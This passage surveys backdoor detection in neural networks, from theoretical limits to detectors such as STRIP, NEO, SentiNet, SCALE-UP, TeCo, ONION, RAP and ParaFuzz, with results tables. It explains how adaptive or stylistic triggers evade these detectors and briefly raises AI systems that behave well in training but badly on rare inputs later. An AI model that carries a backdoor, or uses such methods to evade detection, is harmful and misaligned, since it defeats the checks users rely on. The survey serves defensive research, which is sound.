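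For Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are networks of logic gates, efficient detection is impossible under two cryptographic assumptions. One is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. The other is that programs can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can tell the scrambled versions of two equivalent programs apart. An attacker can then change the circuit's output on just one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and no efficient detector does noticeably better than guessing. A defender with unlimited time would almost always succeed, because the VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially in n, which makes its product with ε = 2⁻ⁿ tiny.

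This is a worst-case result. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though they find it plausible that trained networks are obscure in a looser sense.

### Decision trees: one evaluation is enough

Decision trees allow a much faster test than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and follows a branch after each answer until it reaches a leaf, which holds the label. Suppose that all inputs are equally likely and that the tree has at most s leaves. The test has three steps:

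1. Run the suspect input through the tree and count the different bits that the tree checks on the way. Call this number k.
2. Compute 2⁻ᵏ, which is the share of all inputs that reach the same leaf.
3. Raise an alarm if 2⁻ᵏ is at most δ/s.

If δ = 0.1 and s = 16, the threshold is 0.00625, so the alarm goes off when k is 8 or more. Suppose the original tree checks only the first bit and returns it as the label. To build f*, the attacker makes the tree compare the first 15 bits of the input with those of the trigger, one at a time and in order. At the first mismatch, the tree stops and returns the normal label. If all 15 bits match, it returns the wrong one. This tree has 16 leaves and mislabels 1 input in 32,768.

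The test gets both cases right in the game. The trigger reaches its leaf after 15 checks and raises an alarm, while any input to the original tree needs one check and passes. An attacker who compared only seven bits would avoid the alarm, but f* would mislabel 1 input in 128. The guarantee requires ε below δ²/s², here about 1 in 25,600, so the seven-bit tree would violate the game's rules.

The general proof uses the same trade-off. In a tree with s leaves, the rare leaves, meaning those that each receive at most a share δ/s of inputs, together receive at most a share δ. This limits false alarms to a share δ, even in the backdoored tree, where about 1 in 128 random inputs would set off an alarm in the example. For the same reason, a random trigger probably reaches a common leaf in f. But f and f* disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees. These inputs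 make up at least 2^−(k + k*) of all inputs, where k and k* are the numbers of bits that f and f* check on the trigger. This share cannot exceed ε, so if k is small, k* must be large.

Christiano and colleagues call such a test mechanistic, because it examines how the function arrives at its label. It is the closest this theory comes to probing a network's components. They also give a warning example, found by Thomas Read, of a logical formula that differs from the original on a single input. On random inputs, every gate in it still receives every combination of values at least an eighth of the time. A detector that watched each gate separately would therefore find nothing rare about the trigger, and detectors that examine neurons one at a time could face the same problem. If the defender rewrites the formula in an equivalent form, however, one part is active on only 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ inputs.

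### Controlling false alarms without knowing the trigger

A different approach guarantees only the false positive rate, but needs weaker assumptions. *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies a hypothesis test to each input. The null hypothesis is that some measurement of the input, such as its representation in one layer, follows the same distribution as for clean inputs. The alternative is only that it follows a different distribution. It can't be "this input contains a trigger", because the defender doesn't know how triggered inputs are distributed.

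The defender computes a suspicion score for each of n trusted inputs and sets the threshold so that

share of trusted scores up to the threshold = 1 − α + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

Here α is the highest false positive rate the defender will accept, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The square root is a safety margin, since n trusted inputs give only an approximate distribution of clean scores. With n = 1,000 and α = δ = 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so only about 7 of the 1,000 trusted inputs may score above the threshold.

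When α is smaller than the margin, the guarantee does not apply, and Xian and colleagues use the highest trusted score as the threshold. Direct calculation shows that this works better than their theorem suggests. If clean scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, then with 1,000 trusted inputs the probability that the false positive rate exceeds 1% is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. In the earlier example, half the alarms would be real if the detector raised one false alarm per 10,500 clean inputs. To guarantee that rate with 95% confidence, a defender would need about 31,500 trusted inputs by the direct calculation, and about 200 million by the theorem.

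### The score and its results

The guarantee holds for any score, including a useless one, so Xian and colleagues look for a score that also catches triggers. They first solve a simplified case in which clean data follow a normal distribution, the classifier is linear, and the trigger adds a fixed vector of known length to the input. In this case, the most effective trigger points in the direction of the classifier's weights. The defender can get this direction from the model and derive the best possible test, which measures how far an input has moved along it.

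Real networks do not allow this, so the practical score measures distance from the trusted inputs in all directions:

s(x) = (φ(x) − μ)ᵀ M⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ)

The vector φ(x) is the representation of x near the end of the network, and μ is its average over the trusted inputs. The matrix M describes how much the trusted representations vary in each direction, so a difference from μ raises the score more in directions where they vary little. A plain estimate of M from 1,000 inputs is unstable, so Xian and colleagues mix it with a matrix that treats all directions alike. They give that second matrix a weight β of 0.5 in their main CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign tests and 0.7 for text. The proof that the simplified test is optimal does not apply to this score.

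They compared it with Gao and colleagues' blending test on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic sign images. The table gives the AUROC for seven of the ten image backdoors.

| Backdoor | CIFAR-10, blending | CIFAR-10, distance | GTSRB, blending | GTSRB, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Blended pattern | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
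| Input-specific (SSBA) | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Clean-label (SIG) | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Source-specific (TaCT) | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Adaptive patch | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The distance score did at least as well in every case, and measured false positive rates agreed with the theoretical limit. The largest gain over the blending test, from 0.33 to 0.87, is about 160%, though Xian and colleagues report improvements of up to 300%.

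The text experiments used BERT and two backdoors. On SST-2, a collection of short film-review excerpts, the distance score beat the blending test against both backdoors. Two simpler scores based on the same representations did better than the distance score against SOS, a backdoor that needs several trigger words together. On the longer IMDB reviews, the distance score was the best of the four methods.

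The choice of β matters more than Xian and colleagues suggest when they call its effect minimal. On traffic signs, raising β from 0.3 to 0.6 lowered the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.71 for SIG and from 0.77 to 0.67 for TaCT. A defender without triggered examples cannot tell which value detects more of them. Xian and colleagues instead split the trusted set into two parts, compute μ and M from the larger part, and choose β so that a statistical test finds no difference between the two parts' scores. This helps control the false positive rate but not the detection rate.

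### Missed triggers

A 5% limit on false positives does not guarantee that a detector will catch triggered inputs. A detector that ignored the input and raised an alarm at random 5% of the time would meet the limit and miss 95% of triggered inputs. Xian and colleagues state that nothing can be proved about the detection rate without an assumption about triggered inputs. They also tested two backdoors trained to make the classifier's representations of triggered inputs resemble those of clean inputs. On traffic signs, the AUROC was 0.86 and 0.82 for these backdoors, compared with 0.99 for a simple patch.

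Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a related limit for detectors that judge a whole model. They give the detector the full training set and exact knowledge of the clean distribution, which is more than any real defender has. If the data can take infinitely many values, every such detector does no better than guessing against some combination of clean data and backdoor, even when clean and triggered data overlap very little. If the number of possible values is finite, detection requires a training set that grows with that number, and Pichler and colleagues calculate that this is feasible only for the smallest tabular datasets. They add that detectors can still succeed against particular kinds of backdoor, but only by relying on stated or unstated assumptions about the attacker.

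The false positive guarantee holds only if new clean inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted set. For example, it no longer applies if an operator collects trusted photographs in summer and snow later covers the road signs.

### From the assumptions to real networks

Real attackers do not use random triggers. Photographs of stop signs with yellow squares rarely occur in ordinary traffic, so f and f* can disagree on all of them while ε stays close to zero. The voting method must also predict how the original function would label such a photograph, and examples from ordinary traffic provide little evidence of that. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in the application that interests them most, an AI system that behaves well in training and badly on rare inputs later. Those inputs are not drawn at random either, which is one reason they prefer mechanistic tests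 to relearning.

Gu and colleagues' road-sign networks with and without the backdoor differed by 0.7 percentage points in average accuracy, so they disagreed on at least 0.7% of test images, weighting the classes equally. At that rate (ε = 0.007), the proven guarantee is better than guessing only if the VC dimension is 4 or less. A neural network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of weights. If it were a million, the guarantee would be better than guessing only if f* differed from f on no more than about 1 in 30 million inputs. Detection may still work in practice, because the theorem covers the worst distribution and the worst functions in the class, and photographs may be much easier.

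Formal verification would give a stronger guarantee, a proof that no input close to a given clean example activates the backdoor. But the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that verification becomes computationally demanding for networks of modern size.

More recent theory narrows where the circuit result applies. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. For the backdoor to work, the classifier must learn the rule that separates triggered inputs from clean ones. A defender with as many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn the same rule. If the rule were too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker could not install it by poisoning either.

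Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to produce a fixed phrase when a list of 16 numbers met a secret condition. When the condition depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's model recognised triggers with a balanced accuracy of 86–94%, and the defender's reconstruction reached 85–93%. When the condition combined all 16 numbers in a way that is hard to learn, both accuracies stayed near 50%. The argument does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly, as a dishonest trainer can.

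It also assumes that the defender already has labelled triggered inputs, which detectors that judge single inputs normally lack. Kaneko tried to obtain them by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers. This worked well when the trigger consisted of one or two strings, but when it required ten strings together, most runs failed to reconstruct the rule from 10,000 examples.

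## Experiments that change parts of an image

Image detectors change the image in a way that should expose a trigger, based on an assumption about how triggers behave. Their designers test them on backdoored networks but can rarely guarantee that they will catch a trigger. Five designs published between 2018 and 2023 cover the main options: blending the image with others, covering a region, moving a region to other images, brightening every pixel, and applying many kinds of corruption. Most of the original tests used small images and older networks. Later tests gave quite different results, particularly for blending.

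### Blending with other images

STRIP, the blending test by Gao and colleagues, flags an image when its blends with clean images have a low average entropy. For a classifier with three classes, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, averaged over all the blends, give an entropy of 1.57 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58, while probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.16 bits. An image with the second result is suspect, because something in it determined the label regardless of what was mixed in.

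This example simplifies the method slightly by taking the entropy of the averaged probabilities, whereas STRIP averages the entropies of the separate blends. The two results are the same if every blend has the same probabilities, but can differ widely otherwise. Suppose the network is 98% sure of its label for every blend, but the label varies, with each of the three classes coming up equally often. The averaged probabilities are equal, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. But each blend has an entropy of only 0.16 bits, so STRIP would treat the image as suspect even though its label keeps changing.

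STRIP measures the uncertainty (entropy) of the network's prediction for each blend, and it works only if blending makes clean images ambiguous. This may be why STRIP performed worst on handwritten digits. Predictions for blended clean digits had an average entropy of about 0.2 bits, compared with 0.97 and 1.11 bits for blended clean CIFAR-10 photographs in two backdoored networks.

Using STRIP, Gao and colleagues found a clear gap in entropy between clean and triggered images on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. With one small trigger on CIFAR-10, the lowest entropy among 2,000 clean images was 0.029 bits, while the highest among 2,000 triggered images was below 0.00000001 bits. For traffic signs, ten blends per image were enough, and the check added about 6 milliseconds to a classification that took 4.6 milliseconds. Most of the triggered images that STRIP missed did no harm because the trigger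 had stopped working on them.

STRIP also made no errors when the trigger was a faint Hello Kitty picture that covered the whole image. But STRIP works only if the trigger survives blending and is effective on images of any class. Gao and colleagues trained a source-specific backdoor that made the classifier label images from seven CIFAR-10 classes as "horse". It worked on 98.2% of images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed, but a defender would have needed triggered examples to use the difference, and Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP is not effective against this backdoor.

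STRIP can also fail on triggers that work on every class. *MISA* (2021) reports backdoored networks for traffic signs and clothing images in which the entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. The blended images STRIP uses look unlike anything in the training data, and the networks sometimes failed to respond to the trigger in a blend or gave the blend a label that matched neither of the original images nor the target class.

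### Covering a region and pasting it elsewhere

Covering a patch trigger restores the correct label, and pasting the trigger onto another image changes that image's label. Udeshi, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning*, test for both effects with a detector called NEO. They assume that the trigger fits inside a small square and appears in the same place in every triggered image.

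NEO first finds the image's dominant colour by sorting the pixels into three colour groups and taking the largest. It then covers random positions with a square of that colour, trying up to 400. The colour matters because a yellow square over a yellow sticker would change nothing. Suppose covering one position changes the label from "speed limit" to "stop". The square may have hidden a trigger or a part of the sign that the classifier needed. To find out which, NEO pastes the pixels that the square covered at the same position on clean images of stop signs. If most of those images also change label, it raises an alarm.

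In a test on Gu and colleagues' road-sign network, Udeshi and colleagues mixed 50 triggered images with 450 clean ones and required more than 80% of the pasted images to change label. The results show what the pasting step adds:

| | Triggered images flagged (of 50) | Clean images flagged (of 450) |
|---|---|---|
| After covering | 40 | 15 |
| After covering and pasting | 38 | 8 |

Pasting removed about half of the false alarms and only two correct detections. The final detection rate on road signs was 76%, with a false positive rate of 1.8%. NEO detected 86% of triggered images on a face-recognition network and 100% on a digit classifier. In the earlier example with 10 triggered inputs in 100,000, the road-sign rates would produce about 8 correct alarms and 1,800 false ones.

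Once NEO has confirmed a trigger, it checks only that position in later images. This takes as little as 4.4 milliseconds per image, but NEO would then miss a trigger in a different place. Udeshi and colleagues list triggers spread over several places as NEO's particular weakness. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's 2026 detector uses plausible filler instead of the single colour.

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses Grad-CAM to find the decisive region instead of trying random positions. Grad-CAM draws a heat map of the image regions that contribute most to a given label. It needs the activations and gradients of a late layer, so SentiNet requires white-box access.

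The heat map of a face with a sticker may cover both the sticker and the face. SentiNet therefore divides the image into segments, classifies each one, and picks the two labels with the highest confidence, excluding the original label. It draws heat maps for these two labels and subtracts them from the first map. In this example, the subtraction removes the face and leaves the sticker.

SentiNet then pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean images and counts how many receive the suspect label. A large region may change labels simply by hiding what is underneath, so SentiNet also pastes random noise in the same shape and measures the network's average confidence. If the network remains confident, the region is too small to hide the objects, so its content must have changed the labels. SentiNet fits a curve to the results for clean images and flags any image that falls too far outside it,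 with many changed labels and high confidence under noise.

On a face-recognition network, SentiNet caught 365 of the 368 images on which the trigger worked and wrongly flagged 1 of 400 clean images. SentiNet did much worse on Gu and colleagues' road-sign network, an object detector that locates signs as well as classifying them. It caught 114 of the 134 stop signs on which a flower trigger worked and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean signs. Chou and colleagues attribute this to the network's coarser heat maps, which made the pasted region include unrelated parts of the image.

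Combining results across video frames can reduce such errors. Chou and colleagues filmed a banana with and without a printed adversarial patch next to it. The network had no backdoor, but the patch acts like a trigger because it causes many different images to be classified as one class. SentiNet caught the patch in 93.7% of the frames that contained it and raised false alarms in 9.8% of those that didn't. A majority vote over every ten frames removed all the errors. Speed is a greater obstacle to using SentiNet in cars, because it took about 2.5 seconds per image, mostly to divide the image into segments.

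The choice of images for the pasting test affects which backdoors it can confirm. SentiNet uses images from many classes, so a source-specific trigger, such as one that works only on stop signs, would change few of their labels. NEO uses only images of the class that the classifier predicts when the suspect region is covered. If that prediction is correct, the trigger works on that class. NEO should therefore be able to confirm a source-specific trigger, though this is inferred from its design rather than from a test.

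Neither method suits a trigger that isn't confined to a compact region. A warped image has no sticker to cover or cut out, and an input-specific pattern should stop working when pasted onto a different image. SentiNet also has trouble with large patches. When Chou and colleagues made patches covering more than 35% of the image partly transparent, SentiNet no longer flagged them, but the patches still worked about 90% of the time.

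### Brightening and corrupting the whole image

A defender who changes every pixel does not have to find the trigger. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, multiply all pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and cap the results at the maximum brightness. The suspicion score is the share of these brighter copies that keep the original label:

SPC(x) = (1/|S|) Σₙ 1[ C(n·x) = C(x) ]

Here C(x) is the label of image x, S is the set of factors n, and the bracket equals 1 if the two labels agree and 0 otherwise. An image that keeps its label in four of the five copies scores 0.8.

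On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel with a value of 0.2 rises to 0.6 when tripled and reaches the maximum at a factor of 5. At a factor of 11, every value above 0.09 has reached the maximum, so most of the detail in an ordinary photograph is gone. A patch made of pure black and white pixels doesn't change, so it is an easy case for SCALE-UP, which looks for predictions that stay unusually stable under this scaling.

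Brightening may also work for triggers that are not patches. Guo and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with a patch and an input-specific pattern. In the backdoored networks, confidence in the label predicted before brightening fell as clean images became brighter, but remained fairly stable for triggered images. In a network without a backdoor, it fell for both kinds of image. Brightening may suit an input-specific pattern better than blending does, because blending mixes the image with another that the pattern does not fit.

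There is also a proof that a triggered image keeps the target label under amplification, but it holds only for a simplified model of a network and as the number of poisoned training examples approaches the number of clean ones. Attackers usually poison far less of the data, so the theorem explains the experiments loosely at best.

Some clean images also keep their labels when brightened, much more often in certain classes than in others, so SCALE-UP raises more false alarms on those classes. For defenders who have a few clean images from each class, Guo and colleagues adjust the score using the mean and standard deviation for the predicted class. With five brightening factors, the unadjusted score can take only six values. Even the strictest threshold therefore flags every clean image that keeps its label in all five copies, and the defender would have to add factors to reduce the false positive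 rate further.

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents TeCo, a detector that applies 15 common corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, to an image at five levels of severity. For each corruption, TeCo records the lowest severity that changes the predicted label, or 6 if the label never changes. The suspicion score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers.

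The reasoning is that most corruptions tend to change a clean image's label at a similar severity, while a trigger may keep working at every severity of some corruptions but stop working at the lowest severity of others. With four corruptions instead of 15, a clean image might give 3, 3, 4 and 3, and a triggered one 1, 6, 6 and 2. The standard deviations are 0.43 and 2.28, so a threshold of 1 would flag only the triggered image.

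TeCo thus relies on a trigger being robust to some corruptions and fragile under others. A trigger that survived every corruption, or failed under all of them at the lowest severity, would score zero and pass as clean. This may explain TeCo's lowest AUROC in the main tests, 0.68, which was for a simple patch on CIFAR-10 in a small transformer network called MobileViT. In the same network, TeCo's AUROC for the other six triggers was between 0.81 and 0.96.

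TeCo needs only the classifier's predicted labels and no trusted images, although it may send the classifier up to 75 altered copies of each input. But a defender without trusted images has no data for estimating a detection threshold. Liu and colleagues tried a fixed threshold of 1 for all attacks and datasets, and detection accuracy averaged about 79%. For a convolutional network on TinyImageNet, accuracy was only 65%, even though the average AUROC was 0.97. TeCo's scores ranked the images in nearly the right order, but the threshold was in the wrong place. A few clean images would help to set it, but needing them would remove one of the method's main advantages.

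### Later tests of blending

Liu and colleagues also ran STRIP on the backdoors they used to test TeCo. The table gives STRIP's AUROC for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and for a convolutional network and a vision transformer (Swin) on ImageNet200, a set of larger photographs in 200 classes. The last column gives TeCo's AUROC on CIFAR-10, which was lower than on either ImageNet200 network for every trigger listed.

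| Trigger | STRIP, CIFAR-10, convolutional | STRIP, ImageNet200, convolutional | STRIP, ImageNet200, Swin | TeCo, CIFAR-10, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Blended pattern | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Input-specific (InputAware) | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Invisible, input-specific (LIRA) | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
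| Invisible, input-specific (SSBA) | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

On CIFAR-10, STRIP's AUROC was below 0.5 for three triggers, so the network was usually less sure about blends of triggered images than about blends of clean ones. Blending may disrupt the trigger, which would explain this result. Other researchers found the same weakness against WaNet, a warping attack. STRIP's AUROC for WaNet on CIFAR-10 was 0.475 in tests by Guo and colleagues and 0.39 in tests by Xian and colleagues.

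*WaNet* (2021), which introduced this trigger, argues that earlier defences, including STRIP, NEO and inspection with Grad-CAM, all assume that the trigger is a patch. This is true of NEO but not of STRIP, which detected the Hello Kitty picture. STRIP can detect triggers that cover the whole image, as long as they still work after blending.

The same tests gave conflicting results for other triggers. For a simple patch on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.79, while Guo and colleagues measured 0.989 and Xian and colleagues 1.00. For SSBA, the three results were 0.36, 0.50 and 0.68. Each group trained its own backdoored networks, so differences in training or trigger settings could explain the gaps. An AUROC from a single paper is therefore weak evidence about a whole type of trigger.

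Liu and colleagues say that STRIP's performance also depends partly on the choice of network. On the same ImageNet200 photographs, its AUROC for InputAware was 0.42 in the convolutional network and 0.94 in Swin, so blending does not always disable an input-specific trigger. But transformers are not always easier to protect. On CIFAR-10, STRIP's average AUROC was 0.55 in MobileViT and 0.58 in the convolutional network.

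TeCo was much more consistent, with AUROCs of at least 0.978 for all six triggers in Swin. However, TeCo's designers produced these figures, and its score can also rank inputs in reverse, as it did for one speech trigger.

*Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) tested STRIP on 20 images from one class. The entropies were similar with and without the trigger, and STRIP flagged none of the images. This is enough to show that STRIP misses most triggered images of that class, because a detection rate above about 14% would probably have produced at least one alarm. The test did not cover other classes.

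*An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature* (2024) tests Februus, a defence that removes the hottest region of an image's Grad-CAM heat map and fills it in. The paper reports that the heat maps of triggered images concentrated on the main object, as in clean images. SentiNet starts from the same kind of heat map, so it would probably cut out the wrong region too.

### Attackers who know the detector

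An adaptive attacker knows which detector the defender uses and trains the backdoor to avoid it. Gao and colleagues tried this against STRIP and made the entropies of clean and triggered images similar, while the trigger still worked 99.95% of the time. But the entropies of clean images rose above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, and a defender could notice this before using the network. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an attack that avoided this rise. The two sets of entropies were nearly identical and resembled those from before the attack. Clean accuracy was somewhat lower, at 97.4% instead of 99.1%, as was attack success, at 95.2% instead of 99.97%.

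SentiNet did better in its own test. Patches designed to mislead the classifier without showing up in the heat map succeeded at both only about 10% of the time. But Chou and colleagues ran this test with adversarial patches on a network that nobody had tampered with. A dishonest trainer also controls the network that produces the heat map, and may have more ways to manipulate the heat map.

Guo and colleagues report that SCALE-UP resisted the adaptive attacks they tried. An adapted version of SSBA lowered TeCo's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.87 to 0.59 and still worked 92% of the time, though accuracy on clean images fell from 92.7% to 89.8%. An adapted patch also lowered TeCo's AUROC but became much less effective. On traffic signs and CIFAR-100, TeCo still detected the adapted SSBA attack with an AUROC of 0.91, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the attack is not stable across datasets. But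 an attacker who targets one network does not need that stability and can check whether the attack works before handing the network over.

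## Experiments that change parts of a text

A defender can blend or brighten images because an image is a grid of numbers. Averaging two photographs, or tripling every value in one, gives another grid that a classifier can process. A text is a sequence of words from a fixed vocabulary, and words can't be averaged or multiplied. For example, no word is halfway between "dull" and "guitar". A network does turn each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding, but a defender needs access to the inside of the network to change those numbers.

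Defenders delete, insert or replace words, or paraphrase the whole text. These edits are coarser than changes to pixels. Covering a small part of the sky in a photograph rarely changes what the photograph shows, but deleting "not" from "not funny" reverses the meaning. When an edit changes the classifier's label, the defender has to work out whether the edit removed a trigger or changed the text's meaning.

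### Deleting words: ONION

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, look for words that don't fit the text around them. They measure this by perplexity, which describes how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n words,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

Here P is the probability that the language model gives to word wᵢ after reading the words before it. If the model gave every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50, as if it had to choose between 50 equally likely words each time. ONION uses GPT-2, an early public language model, and computes a score for each word:

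fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

ONION gives each word i the score p₀ − pᵢ, where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole text and pᵢ is the perplexity without that word. It deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the remaining text to the classifier.

Suppose that the word "cf" makes a film-review classifier label negative reviews positive, and that the input is "The plot cf made no sense". The perplexities in this table are invented:

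| Word removed | Perplexity | Score fᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 620 | |
| The | 700 | −80 |
| plot | 650 | −30 |
| cf | 85 | 535 |
| made | 590 | 30 |
| no | 640 | −20 |
| sense | 560 | 60 |

With a threshold of 100, ONION deletes only "cf", so the classifier receives an ordinary negative review. With a threshold of 50, it also deletes "sense", leaving "The plot made no". Qi and colleagues set the threshold as low as they can without reducing accuracy on clean texts, so they need no triggered examples to choose it.

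ONION repairs texts but does not report which ones contained a trigger. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) turns ONION into a detector by treating a large change in perplexity as a sign that the input contains a trigger. The paper's own detector uses activations instead.

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on film reviews (SST-2), possibly offensive tweets (OffensEval) and news articles on four topics (AG News). They used BERT and an older kind of network. Four of the five backdoors responded to inserted words and one to an inserted sentence. On average, ONION lowered attack success by 56 percentage points and clean accuracy by about one.

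For BERT on SST-2, with one rare trigger word per sentence, ONION deleted the trigger from 690 of 912 triggered sentences. The classifier gave the target label to every sentence that kept the trigger and to 18% of those that lost it. Some of that 18% were probably ordinary mistakes, since the classifier also mislabelled about 9% of clean sentences.

ONION deleted at least one word from 29% of the clean sentences. Qi and colleagues report 90% accuracy on the sentences that lost no words and 82% on the others, although they write that such deletions have little effect. The deletions may not explain the whole gap, because the words ONION deletes by mistake are mostly rare, and sentences with rare words may be harder to classify anyway.

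### Triggers with no single word to remove

ONION depends on the trigger containing a word that is out of place. If the trigger is a sentence structure, as in "When the credits rolled, the plot still made no sense", every word fits. Deleting "credits" or "rolled" makes the sentence less fluent, so perplexity rises and that word's score is negative. No word has a high score, so ONION deletes nothing and the trigger stays in the text.

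If the trigger is a style such as biblical prose, ONION may delete some of the unusual words, like "hath", but the tone and sentence structure remain. Even an inserted trigger can escape detection if it is a natural sentence, because deleting one of its words leaves a broken sentence. When Qi and colleagues tested an inserted sentence on BERT and SST-2, ONION lowered attack success only from 100% to 75.6%.

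### Inserting a word: RAP

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, insert a word and look for over-robustness. They first checked how much a trigger depends on the text around it. When they put a trigger word into texts made up of random words, two backdoored classifiers still chose the target class more than 99.5% of the time. Adding one more word to a triggered text should therefore make little difference, while the right word could noticeably lower the classifier's confidence in a clean text. The score is the drop in confidence:

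δ(x) = p(x) − p(x + r)

Here p is the probability that the classifier gives to a class the defender wants to protect, such as "not spam", and x + r is the text x with the word r at the front. The text is suspicious if adding r lowers p only slightly.

Yang and colleagues could rarely find an existing word that lowered confidence by a controlled amount in all clean texts. They take a rare word instead and adjust only its embedding. Using trusted texts from the protected class, they minimise the average of

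λ · max(0, c_low − δ) + max(0, δ − c_up)

This is zero when the drop lies between the two limits, and λ sets how much weight the lower limit gets. The lower limit, for example 0.1, makes the drop large enough to measure. The upper limit keeps the word from becoming so strong that it also overcomes the trigger. The other weights stay the same, so the classifier's predictions for texts without the word do not change. For a false positive rate of 1%, the defender sets the threshold so that 1% of the trusted texts have a smaller drop.

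RAP needs white-box access to adjust the embedding, but after that it takes only two predictions per text. ONION computes a perplexity for every word, and IMDB reviews are often more than 200 words long.

Yang and colleagues compared RAP with ONION and with STRIP-ViTA, a version of Gao and colleagues' blending test that replaces some of the words in a text. They tested all three methods on BERT, using three collections of reviews (IMDB, Yelp and Amazon) and two of possibly toxic comments (Twitter and Jigsaw). Each triggered text contained one trigger word or one trigger sentence. The table gives the lowest and highest percentage of triggered texts that each method missed across the five collections, at a false positive rate of about 1%.

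| Trigger | STRIP-ViTA | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 3.9–72.8 | 3.5–52.2 | 0–0.2 |
| Rare word, attacker changed only its embedding | 1.1–87.9 | 3.6–55.9 | 0.02–9.7 |
| Sentence | 1.4–82.8 | 93.6–100 | 0–1.4 |

Swapping words can remove the trigger. If STRIP-ViTA replaces 40% of the words in a text, a single trigger word has a 40% chance of being replaced. When that happens, the predictions vary as they would for a clean text.

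ONION did worst on toxic comments. Swear words are often rare, so ONION deletes them along with the trigger. The classifier then labels the offensive comment inoffensive, as the attacker wanted, even though the trigger is gone.

RAP also worked when users had retrained the backdoored classifier on their own clean data, missing at most 8.9% of triggered texts. But each inserted word protects only one class, so a defender who cannot guess the target class must prepare a word for every class. Yang and colleagues expect that attackers could narrow the gap RAP measures by training a classifier to stay confident when someone adds words to clean texts, but they did not test this.

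Later results for RAP were far worse. In *ParaFuzz*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran RAP on 24 backdoored sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, a US government competition on finding backdoors. RAP caught fewer than 15% of triggered texts on 21 of them. On IMDB reviews, with a backdoor in a trigger word's embedding, it caught 11.1%. Yang and colleagues had measured 99.5% for the same kind of attack on the same reviews.

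Yan and colleagues attribute RAP's weaker results to their small trusted sets, which for TrojAI had only 20 texts. Twenty scores are too few to estimate a 1% threshold reliably. Some TrojAI triggers also work only in one half of the text, and the word RAP adds can push them out of that half. RAP's near-perfect results therefore seem to require many more trusted texts than some defenders have.

### Paraphrasing the whole text: ParaFuzz

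Yan and colleagues' own detector rewrites the text and looks for fragility. If a classifier relies on meaning, a paraphrase should keep its label. If it relies on a trigger that the paraphrase has removed, the correct label should return. The score has only two values:

s(x) = 1 if F(x) ≠ F(G(x)), and 0 otherwise

F is the classifier and G is the paraphraser, which was ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 in the experiments. The detector needs only labels from the classifier, and it raises an alarm when the score is 1.

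The method fails if the paraphraser keeps the trigger. Given a plain request, ChatGPT mostly replaced a few words with synonyms and kept the sentence structure. Three requests with more careful wording, which allowed changes to structure or asked for a simpler text, exposed only 18–30% of syntactic triggers and 41–57% of biblical-style triggers.

ParaFuzz therefore searches for a better instruction, using a technique from software testing called fuzzing. The search has four steps:

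1. A separate tool examines the classifier and constructs a substitute trigger, which usually looks nothing like the real one. ParaFuzz adds it to trusted texts to create artificial triggered examples.
2. ParaFuzz tries several instructions, such as "Narrate like a storyteller", and measures how well each separates these examples from clean texts.
3. It takes the best instruction and asks ChatGPT for variations on its key words and structure, along with random changes.
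4. It keeps a variation that beats the best score so far or exposes an artificial example that no earlier instruction exposed, and repeats the process.

The search took 144 minutes on average. Once it was finished, each text took about three seconds to paraphrase.

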